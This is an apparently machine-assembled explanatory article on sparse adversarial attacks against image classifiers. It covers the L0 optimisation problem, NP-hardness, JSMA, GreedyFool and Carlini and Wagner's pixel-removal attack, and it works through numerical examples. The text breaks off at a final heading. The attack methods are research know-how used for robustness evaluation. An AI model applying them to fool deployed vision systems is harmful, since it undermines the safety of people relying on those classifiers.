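# Finding the fewest pixels that change an image classifier's answer: sparse adversarial search as constrained optimisation

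## The problem as constrained optimisation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on labelled pictures. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a small, well-chosen change to a picture, often one that a person wouldn't notice, can make such a network return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack.

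The best-known attacks on image classifiers change every pixel slightly, whereas sparse attacks change only a handful of pixels, by any amount. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compared such changes to failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, gave another reason to study them: the few decisive inputs may show what a classifier's decision depends on. Both purposes lead to the same constrained optimisation problem, which is to minimise the number of changed pixels subject to the classifier's answer changing.

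### Scores, confidence and margin

A greyscale picture with $n$ pixels is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Two common collections of test pictures are CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and pictures of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and pictures that researchers often scale to 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels.

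For each class $j$ the classifier computes a raw score, the logit $z_j$, and it returns the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in it. The margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

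The classifier's answer is correct while the margin is positive and changes once the margin falls below zero. Softmax makes $p_y/p_j$ equal to $e^{z_y - z_j}$, so the margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's probability to the highest probability among the other classes. If the correct class has a probability of 60% and the runner-up has 30%, the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69.

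An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the picture $x$, giving $x + \delta$. The support of $\delta$ is the set of positions where it is not zero. The box constraint requires every altered value to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Without this constraint, the problem can become trivial. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, a large enough change to any single pixel with a nonzero weight could flip the answer, so the minimum would be one pixel for every picture.

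### Measuring the size of a change

Four measures of $\delta$ appear in the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 counts the changed entries, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one entry. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) described L0, L2 and L∞ as the three in wide use and declined to say which best matches human perception.

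L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double its count. A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change from black to white. An attack that minimises the count therefore tends to push its few pixels to extremes. Croce and Hein note that the results are usually easy to see, so some researchers also cap the size of each change. The count is also constant almost everywhere and jumps when a pixel's change reaches zero, so an optimiser cannot use its gradient (the list of slopes that gives the direction to move) to work out which pixels to leave out.

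Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, point to a further difficulty, that the perturbations within an L0 limit do not form a convex set. Under an L2 or L∞ limit they do, so the midpoint between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Under an L0 limit of one pixel, brightening either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is allowed, but the midpoint between those two perturbations changes both pixels and breaks the limit. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, drew this for an imaginary picture of three pixels. The one-pixel changes form three perpendicular lines that cross at the original picture, and the two-pixel changes form three planes. An ordinary gradient method moves in small steps through a convex region, but here it would have to return to the original picture to get from one line to another. The L1 limit is convex, and many algorithms, including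 SparseFool, use it as a relaxation, an easier problem solved in place of the original.

Colour pictures raise a bookkeeping question that makes published numbers hard to compare. Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{c=1,2,3} \mathbf{1}[\delta_{ic} \neq 0]$$

Carlini and Wagner count the same way, as do Zhong and Liu. Cinà and colleagues count single colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, also count values in their basic method, and their pictures use pure red, green or blue to mark points where only one channel changed. Both conventions are cases of a more general one in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018), which divides the entries into groups and counts the groups that contain at least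 one change. A colour pixel is then a group of three entries. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers single entries, pixels and larger groups with one algorithm.

A perturbation that touches $p$ pixels changes at least $p$ values and at most $3p$, and the same bounds hold between the minimum pixel count and the minimum value count. A budget of 24 values can therefore cover anywhere from 8 pixels with all three channels changed to 24 pixels with one channel changed in each. A paper's formula does not always show which count it uses. Su and colleagues write the image as a vector with one entry per pixel, which suggests greyscale, but their search stores each change as five numbers (two coordinates and three colour values), so it counts pixels.

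### Three forms of the problem

The fixed-budget form allows at most $k$ changed pixels and lowers the confidence as far as it will go:

$$\min_\delta \; p_y(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k, \;\; 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the problem in almost exactly this form in *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service*. They call these pixels "sensitive points" and look for them to filter them out before the picture reaches the classifier. Their formula omits the box constraint, but their search enforces it by redrawing any value outside the valid range. Many attacks of this form lower the margin instead of the confidence.

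The minimum-norm form swaps the goal and the constraint. It asks for the fewest changes that alter the answer:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0, \;\; 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

The weighted-sum form puts both quantities into one objective, with a price $\lambda$ on each changed entry:

$$\min_\delta \; \ell(x+\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

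Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Carlini and Wagner tested several such losses and found that the choice matters a great deal. All three forms are written for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, so its objective or constraint refers to that class instead.

#### From a series of budgets to the minimum

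Let $g(k)$ be the lowest margin that changing at most $k$ pixels can produce. Any change allowed with $k$ pixels is also allowed with $k+1$, so $g$ never rises as $k$ grows. The smallest $k$ with $g(k) < 0$ solves the minimum-norm form. Croce and Hein raise $k$ step by step until the class changes. Binary search also works because $g$ never rises, and for a 1,024-pixel image whose class some change can flip, it finds the minimum in ten fixed-budget searches.

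All of this assumes that each search is exact, but in practice the searches are heuristic. A search at $k = 4$ may fail even though changing some set of four pixels would change the classifier's answer. The smallest $k$ at which a search succeeds is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum.

Solving the minimum-norm form shows whether a budget of $k$ is enough to change the answer, but not how low the confidence could go within that budget. The minimum-norm form does save work in evaluations. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of tested images for which the search finds a change that alters the answer. Cinà and colleagues had to run the fixed-budget attacks separately for budgets of 24, 50 and 100 values, while a single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the success rate for every budget.

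#### Lower confidence without a changed answer

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, already listed confidence reduction and misclassification as separate goals. For some years, confidence reduction attracted little interest as a goal in itself. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) noted that it had uses in active learning, where a program selects the examples that people should label next, but that the adversarial literature had not explored it. Wang and colleagues conflate the two goals. They define sensitive points as pixels whose change produces a wrong answer, but their formula minimises confidence.

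Lowering the confidence in the true class changes the answer only when another class overtakes it. With $K$ classes, a confidence above 1/2 guarantees that the answer stands, since no other class can have more. A confidence below $1/K$ guarantees that the answer has changed, since some other class must then be above $1/K$. Between those values, the confidence in the true class isn't enough to determine whether the answer has changed. On CIFAR-10 this range runs from 10% to 50%, and a true class at 12% still wins if the other nine are each just under 10%. On ImageNet the range starts at 0.1%. Su and colleagues stopped their ImageNet search once the confidence in the true class fell below 5%, and then had to check separately whether another class had overtaken it.

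The change that most lowers confidence in the correct class may not change the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the correct one a probability of 60%, and an attack may change one pixel. Listing the correct class first, changing pixel A would produce probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and changing pixel B would produce 45%, 50% and 5%. A search that minimises confidence in the correct class picks A, which leaves the answer unchanged, although B would have changed it. So searching with a series of budgets finds the minimum-norm solution only if each search lowers the margin, or at least checks the label of every candidate.

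#### The price per pixel

The weighted-sum form is convenient for optimisers because its only hard constraint is the box, but the weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Szegedy and colleagues had used such a sum with L2 in place of the count and, according to Carlini and Wagner, repeated the whole optimisation for many weights to find the smallest successful change. Zhu and colleagues report that choosing a fixed weight usually takes trial and error with the L0 count too.

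Zhu and colleagues address this by lowering the penalty $\lambda$ in stages. They start near a value so high that the best perturbation is zero, and begin each later stage from the previous result. Within a stage, the algorithm takes a gradient step and then considers each entry of the perturbation separately. It keeps an entry only if the benefit, measured by a squared distance, exceeds a threshold proportional to $\lambda$, and otherwise resets it to zero. The algorithm also limits how many new entries can be added per stage, because a slight decrease in $\lambda$ could otherwise add many at once. In targeted attacks with a randomly chosen target class and a cap on the size of each change, the method altered 43% fewer entries on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet than the earlier methods they compared.

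Some minima are out of reach for every price, however. Suppose the lowest margins for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels are 1.5, 1.4, −0.1 and −2.0, and let the margin itself serve as the loss. Two pixels are enough to change the answer. Yet with $\lambda$ below about 1.17 the cheapest option is three pixels, above that it is none, and two never wins. The fault lies in rewarding the attack for pushing the margin far below zero. Cinà and colleagues avoid it with a loss that is exactly zero once the answer has changed and at least 1 before that, and with a price of $1/d$ per entry, where $d$ is the number of entries. The whole penalty can then never exceed 1, so any success beats any failure, and among successes the sparsest has the lowest total. With an exact count the weighted sum and the minimum-norm form have the same solutions. (The attack itself replaces the count with a smooth approximation,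 so this equivalence holds only approximately for what it computes.)

### A four-pixel example

All of these quantities fit into a picture of four grey pixels, $x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5)$, and a classifier with two classes whose margin is a linear score:

$$m(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + 0.5x_4 - 0.05$$

For this picture the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 1.5, which with two classes corresponds to 82% confidence. An attack has to bring the score below zero, so it should darken pixels with positive weights and brighten pixel 2, whose weight is negative. The box constraint limits how much each pixel can change.

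| Pixel | Weight | Value | Best move | Room | Largest fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | down to 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | up to 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | down to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | down to 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Raising pixel 2 to 1 takes the score to −0.1 and flips the answer. No other pixel can flip it alone. Pixel 1 has the largest weight, but it is already fairly dark, so blackening it only lowers the score to 0.3. The confidence falls from 82% to 57% and the answer stays the same, so this change achieves confidence reduction but not misclassification.

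The other measures lead to different perturbations. The table lists the smallest perturbation under each measure that brings the score exactly to zero. Going slightly further changes the classifier's answer.

| Measure minimised | Change to pixels 1 to 4 | Pixels changed | Total change | L2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0, +0.75, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L1 | −0.4, +0.15, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
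| L2 | −0.32, +0.21, −0.11, −0.05 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| L∞ | −0.23, +0.23, −0.23, −0.23 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

L1 measures the total change, so minimising it means starting with the pixel that has the most effect per unit. Pixel 1 moves by its maximum of 0.4, which lowers the score by 1.2, and pixel 2 supplies the remaining 0.3 by moving 0.15. The total of 0.55 is less than the 0.75 required if pixel 2 moves alone, but it changes two pixels instead of one. L2 counts large moves more than proportionally, so minimising it spreads the change over all four pixels in proportion to their weights. L∞ counts only the largest move, so once one pixel has moved by 0.23, the others can move as far without increasing the norm.

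In the fixed-budget form, the lowest scores with one to four pixels are −0.1, −1.3, −1.8 and −2.05, which reduce the confidence to 47.5%, 21%, 14% and 11%. In the weighted-sum form, with the score as the loss, the optimum includes a pixel when changing it can lower the score by more than $\lambda$. A $\lambda$ between 1.2 and 1.6 selects pixel 2 alone. At $\lambda = 1$ the optimum has two pixels, one more than necessary, and at $\lambda = 2$ it has none, so the attack fails. We don't know the right interval for $\lambda$ before solving the problem.

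The linear case is easy at any input size. Each pixel contributes to the score independently of the others, so the best set of $k$ pixels is the $k$ with the largest values of weight times available room, given in the last column of the first table. If a set left out one of these and included a pixel with a smaller value, swapping the two would lower the score further. Adding pixels in descending order of this value until the running total exceeds the original score therefore gives the smallest set. For a colour pixel, the value is the sum of the products over its three channels. With more than two classes, one makes a separate list for each rival class and keeps the shortest result.

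### Why the general case is hard

A neural network breaks the independence on which the ranking rests. Most networks contain units that compute relu(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a picture whose first three pixels are black and a margin of

$$m(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.2x_3$$

Whitening pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone has no effect, but whitening both takes the margin to −0.5. A method that ranks pixels by their individual effects picks pixel 3 first, because it is the only one that has an effect alone. The method then has to add pixels 1 and 2 anyway, so it changes three pixels when two are enough.

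An attacker with white-box access has the model's gradients, not just the outputs that black-box access gives, and could still treat the network as linear near the current picture and rank pixels by gradient times room to move. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines how well this works. A Taylor expansion bounds the error for a pixel with $C$ colour channels by $L_iC/2$, where $L_i$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as that pixel changes. When an attack changes each value only slightly, the corresponding error shrinks with the step size. A sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white in one step, so its error does not shrink in this way.

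The gradient was a poor predictor of how adding a pixel changes the margin. At states that a search reaches within its first thousand steps, the correlation between the predicted and true changes was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models built to withstand L2 or L∞ attacks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two models hardened against sparse attacks by adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), it was −0.29 and −0.13, so pixels with higher predicted changes tended to have lower true ones. Interaction between pixels seems to have been the smaller problem at these states, since the effect of exchanging one pixel for another correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the two separate effects. This is encouraging for searches that measure real effects, but testing two-pixel exchanges cannot rule out combinations of many pixels like the one above.

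Trying every combination would take too long. A picture of 1,024 pixels has about 9.3 trillion sets of five pixels, and testing each set once would take 107 days at a million pictures per second. The search also has to try different colours for each set. Even if each colour channel can only be 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours and five pixels have 32,768 combinations, which raises the time to more than 9,600 years. For twenty pixels, a common limit in tests on CIFAR-10, there are around 5 × 10⁴¹ sets before counting colours.

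The number of subsets does not by itself make the problem hard, since a linear classifier has just as many and sorting finds the best one without checking them all. For neural networks, the proof of hardness comes from complexity theory. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

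Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the minimum-norm form for inputs made of zeros and ones, calling it "minimum change required". The task is to decide whether flipping at most $k$ entries of an input can change a model's output. For a perceptron, a linear score with a threshold, they prove that ranking the entries by importance solves the problem, as in the four-pixel example. The problem is also easy for decision trees, but it is NP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks.

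The hardness proof encodes vertex cover, a classic graph problem, as a classifier. A vertex cover is a set of points in a graph that touches every line between points, and deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most $k$ points is NP-complete. The classifier has one pixel per point and one unit per line, and each unit is on when at least one of its line's two end points has a white pixel. A final unit is on only when all of these units are. Relu units can carry out these operations; the term relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in the earlier example is an "and" of two pixels. If the graph has any lines, the output for an all-black picture is "off", and switching it to "on" with at most $k$ pixels means finding a vertex cover of at most $k$ points. In a triangle, no single point touches all three lines, so the minimum is two pixels. A fast exact algorithm for sparse attacks would therefore give a fast algorithm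 for vertex cover, and so for every problem in NP.

Real pixels take grey values, which Barceló and colleagues do not treat, but the same network handles them. If both ends of some line stay black, the unit for that line outputs exactly 0 whatever the other pixels are, and this is enough to hold the final unit at 0. Changing the image's classification therefore still requires finding a cover, even when pixels can be half-white. The proof needs only a few layers, so the problem is hard even for networks that are not very deep. Cinà and colleagues cite an older result, by Davis and co-authors in 1997, for the hardness of L0 problems. That result concerns approximating signals with few components, so the theorem of Barceló and colleagues applies more directly to classifiers.

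NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It shows that no fast method finds the minimum for every network and every picture, but the networks in the proof are built to encode graph puzzles rather than trained on photographs. For a particular photograph and trained network, the smallest set may be easy to find, and a search may well have found it without anyone being able to tell. If a search finds seven pixels that change the answer, the minimum is at most seven. Ruling out six requires a proof that covers every set of six pixels and every colour they could take.

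## Adding pixels pair by pair with the saliency map attack

An attack can look for a small set of pixels by starting from the unaltered picture and changing more pixels until the classifier's answer changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an early sparse attack by Papernot and colleagues, works this way. It is targeted and needs white-box access.

### Scoring pixels and pairs

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of class and pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which that class's score rises as that pixel gets brighter, starting from the current image. Papernot and colleagues illustrated its use with a tiny network trained to compute the logical "and" of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 takes the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in that region and small where either input is near 0,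 so it shows where a small change has a large effect.

For a target class $t$, JSMA reduces the table to two numbers per pixel, the effect on the target's logit and the total effect on all the other logits:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency of pixel $i$ is then

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

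The two sign conditions exclude any pixel that, if brightened, would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other classes. A version that darkens pixels reverses both inequalities.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds the two pixels' values of $a$, does the same for $b$, and applies the same rule to the sums. In the paper's example, one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Their sums are $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, which meet both conditions and give a score of 26.55.

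Each of these pixels favours the target on its own, since $a$ exceeds $b$ by 4.9 for one and by 5.5 for the other. The pairing mainly compensates for sign conditions that are too strict. It does not find pixels that work only in combination, because a pair's score uses only the two pixels' separate derivatives. In the earlier ReLU example, whitening pixels 1 and 2 together changes the answer, but both have a derivative of zero while they are black, so the pair's score is also zero.

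Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, and they reported better results this way. If they had used the softmax probabilities instead, which add up to 1, the other classes would together lose whatever the target gained, so $b_i$ would always be $-a_i$. The two sign conditions would then become one, and the best pair would be the two pixels with the largest $a$.

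Later tests comparing logits with probabilities gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, needed an average of 52 changes with logits and 18 with probabilities, counting only the easiest target class for each picture. Carlini and Wagner found that probabilities needed fewer changes on digits but more on CIFAR-10. Probabilities fail on extremely confident networks because their derivatives are almost zero there. On digit classifiers made overconfident by defensive distillation, Wiyatno and Xu's success rate was 0.1% with probabilities and 100% with logits.

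### The loop

JSMA repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current picture.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and choose the best.
3. Set both pixels to full intensity.
4. Remove both from the search.
5. Stop if the network returns the target class, the pixel budget is used up or no pixels are left. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The attack can use smaller steps, but Papernot and colleagues found that these increased the number of changed pixels. With full steps, each pixel can change only once. They describe the resulting method as a best-first search without backtracking.

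### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 (784-pixel) greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a small network called LeNet that labelled 99.41% of the test pictures correctly. The attack tried to make the network label each of 30,000 pictures as each of the nine other digits, which makes 270,000 attempts. The budget for each attempt was 56 pairs, or 112 pixels.

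JSMA reached the target in 97.10% of the attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. The attack failed most often when the target was a 1 or a 7, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets. Most of the variation between digits came from the number of pixels needed to leave the original class. Once a picture had left it, the remaining distance to the target was similar across digits.

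Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening leaves the network with less information for recognising any digit. A simpler explanation is that the box constraint limits the attack to the strokes, because the rest of an MNIST picture is mostly black already and black pixels cannot get darker.

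Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to people recruited online. Participants recognised 97.4% of the unaltered pictures as digits and named 95.3% correctly. With up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, the figures were 95% and 90%. Above that threshold, the share named correctly dropped to 71%. The threshold equals the attack's budget of 112 pixels, and the average successful attack changed only about 32. The researchers conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but they tested whether participants could still read the digits, not whether they noticed the altered pixels.

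The 97% success rate also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same budget on a LeNet they had trained more thoroughly, and it succeeded in 87% of attempts. On a second, less accurate LeNet, the success rate was 96.7%.

### A better score

The sum $b_i$ gives all the other classes equal weight, however unlikely they are. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA rejects this pixel, although the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. In an example from Combey and colleagues, the network gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and the rest zero. If the target is the class at 49%, the attack should push down the class at 50%, but JSMA gives just as much weight to the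 classes already at zero.

Their weighted version multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's probability. The weights follow from calculus, since the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability is

$$(1 - p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Another version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by how far the pixel can still move. The original score leaves out this factor, so it can select a pixel that is almost white and can barely be brightened. In the four-pixel example, the factor moves pixel 2, which can change the answer on its own, ahead of pixel 1.

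Both corrections helped in targeted attacks on test pictures:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages cover only successful attempts, so the improved versions' averages include difficult pictures on which JSMA failed. The table therefore probably understates the gain in sparsity. On CIFAR-10 the counts are of single colour values, as is usual for JSMA.

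*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) also traced JSMA's weakness to its score. The study split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 192 of them designed for the L0 count. On MNIST, JSMA ranked around thirtieth of the 192. It had to change 17% of the pixels to bring the network's accuracy below 1%, while the best combination needed 10%. Replacing the saliency map with another attack's score, or leaving it out, almost always improved the result. These attacks were untargeted and changed one pixel at a time, so the ranking does not cover the pair search.

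Wiyatno and Xu removed the attacker's need to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Their non-targeted version lowers the score of the correct class instead of raising that of a chosen one. Their maximal version considers every class and both directions at each step, and records earlier changes to avoid alternately brightening and darkening the same pixel. In one set of tests, the maximal version changed fewer values than the original attack on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The comparison favours the original because its figures again count only the easiest target class for each picture, which an attacker has to try all nine targets to find.

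### The cost of searching pairs

An MNIST picture has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. The ImageNet pictures that Carlini and Wagner used have 268,203 colour values each, and they estimated that searching all pairs would take 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, operations per step. They report that the success rate falls dramatically without the search over pairs, so they counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture.

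The formula does not require this much work. As long as the sums have the right signs, swapping a pixel for one with a higher $a$ and a lower $b$ always raises the pair's score. A pixel that two others beat on both counts therefore cannot belong to the best pair, and a program can discard all such pixels before comparing pairs. Sheatsley and colleagues also point to the computation required for the full Jacobian, which grows with the number of classes. But the score depends only on the gradient of the target's logit and the gradient of the sum of the others, so two gradient computations are enough for any number of classes.

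Even with a faster pair search, the attack would still rely on derivatives. In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) show an ImageNet picture on which a version of JSMA that changes one value at a time made almost no progress in 3,000 steps. Their attack multiplies each derivative by how far the value can still move, and uses the results to pick one value to raise and one to lower. It then tests ten random changes to each value on the network and keeps the best result. On the same picture, it reached the target in fewer than 400 steps.

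### Derivatives and full-range changes

JSMA uses the derivative at a pixel's current brightness to predict the effect of turning that pixel fully white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports low correlations between predicted and true effects, and the predictions can be especially misleading for the top-ranked pixels, which are the ones JSMA would choose. On two ImageNet models hardened against L∞ attacks, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions was predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. These measurements come from states that a different search had reached, so they do not show how often JSMA itself goes wrong.

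Testing each change on the network avoids this error. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gradient only to choose the order in which it visits the pixels. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of extreme changes to the three colour channels and keeps the one that lowers the margin most. One pass over a CIFAR-10 picture takes 8,192 evaluations of the network.

However, accurate measurements do not help much if the search tries pixels in a poor order. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GreedyPixel with a budget of 20 pixels on nine hardened CIFAR-10 models, and 48% to 69% of the pictures were still classified correctly. The paper's own search also tests every change, but it updates its ranking and can replace pixels it has already chosen. It left 3% to 12% of the pictures correctly classified.

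### Dropping pixels that are no longer needed

JSMA never removes a pixel from its set, so a pixel that looked useful at the start still adds to the count, even though later additions may have made it redundant. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a second stage to remove redundant pixels. Its first stage also uses the gradient to add pixels, but at each step it readjusts all the pixels chosen so far. The second stage goes through the chosen pixels, starting with the smallest change, and restores each one to its original value. If the remaining changes still fool the network at some strength, the pixel is dropped from the set.

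On CIFAR-10, GreedyFool changed 5.98 pixels on average and JSMA changed 18.51, both with 100% success. The two attacks also add pixels differently, so removing pixels explains only part of the gap. Removal does have an advantage in principle, because derivatives predict its effect better than the effect of adding pixels. On four hardened ImageNet models, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 between the predicted and true effects of removing a pixel, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

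## Removing pixels one by one with Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, published four years before GreedyFool, works entirely by removing pixels, whereas GreedyFool removes redundant pixels only in its second stage. The attack starts with every pixel free to change and freezes pixels at their original values until the remaining ones can no longer change the answer. Like JSMA, it is targeted and needs white-box access, but JSMA starts with an empty set and adds pixels.

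### The steps

The count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the attack relies on a second attack that minimises the L2 length of the perturbation instead:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels, which gives a perturbation $\delta$ that produces the target class.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the attack's loss at the altered picture $x + \delta$.
4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ at its original value.
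5. Return to step 2, starting from the perturbation just found. When the L2 attack fails, stop and output the last perturbation that worked.

The product $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ multiplies a slope by a change, so it estimates how much pixel $i$ contributes to the fall in the loss. "Smallest" here means closest to zero, because a pixel that lowers the loss has a negative product, and the lowest signed value would belong to the most useful pixel. The released program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), multiplies absolute values instead. For colour pictures, it adds up a pixel's three colour changes before taking the absolute value. A pixel that gains as much red as it loses green then scores zero, and the program may freeze it early even if the change matters.

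The program also freezes several pixels per round at first, up to nine if all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have changed. Once 11 or fewer pixels differ from the original, it freezes one per round.

Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, and ended up with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. This is a little surprising, because at an exact L2 minimum the gradients of the distance and loss terms cancel, so $\delta_i$ is proportional to $-g_i$ and both rules rank the pixels identically. The advantage of using the gradient must come from cases where the two terms don't cancel, such as when a pixel is already fully black or white, or when the L2 attack stops before it has converged.

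The removal score in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is the same product with the sign reversed. It was fairly reliable on ImageNet models, as the previous section described, but less so on CIFAR-10. Its rank correlation with the true effect of a removal was 0.25 or less on seven of twelve models. Those measurements come from searches with few pixels and large changes, which resemble the last rounds of Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the early rounds most changes are small, and derivatives should better predict the effect of undoing them. The attack also solves the L2 problem again after each removal, so the remaining pixels can compensate for the one removed.

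### Minimal and minimum sets

Carlini and Wagner call the resulting set of pixels "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". A set that can change the classifier's answer is minimal if removing any pixel makes it fail, and minimum if no smaller set can change the answer. The attack never restores a pixel it has removed, so one bad removal can prevent it from finding a minimum set.

The attack does not guarantee a minimal set either, because it stops at the first removal that fails without trying the others. The four-pixel picture from the first section shows this. Its score starts at 1.5 and has to fall to zero.

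| Round | Allowed pixels | L2 solution | Contributions to the fall | Pixel frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.32, +0.21, −0.11, −0.05 | 0.95, 0.42, 0.11, 0.03 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.32, +0.21, −0.11 | 0.96, 0.43, 0.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | −0.35, +0.23 | 1.04, 0.46 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | none | – | – |

Pixel 1 can lower the score by only 1.2 before it is black, so round 4 fails and the attack returns pixels 1 and 2, although pixel 2 alone would have been enough. The L2 solution relies more on pixel 1 because its slope is steeper, and the ranking does not include how far each pixel could still move. Testing the other removals after a failure would have found the one-pixel answer, but would have taken up to $k-1$ more L2 attacks for a set of $k$ pixels. Even then, the L2 attack is a heuristic and can fail on a set that works.

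### Logits instead of probabilities

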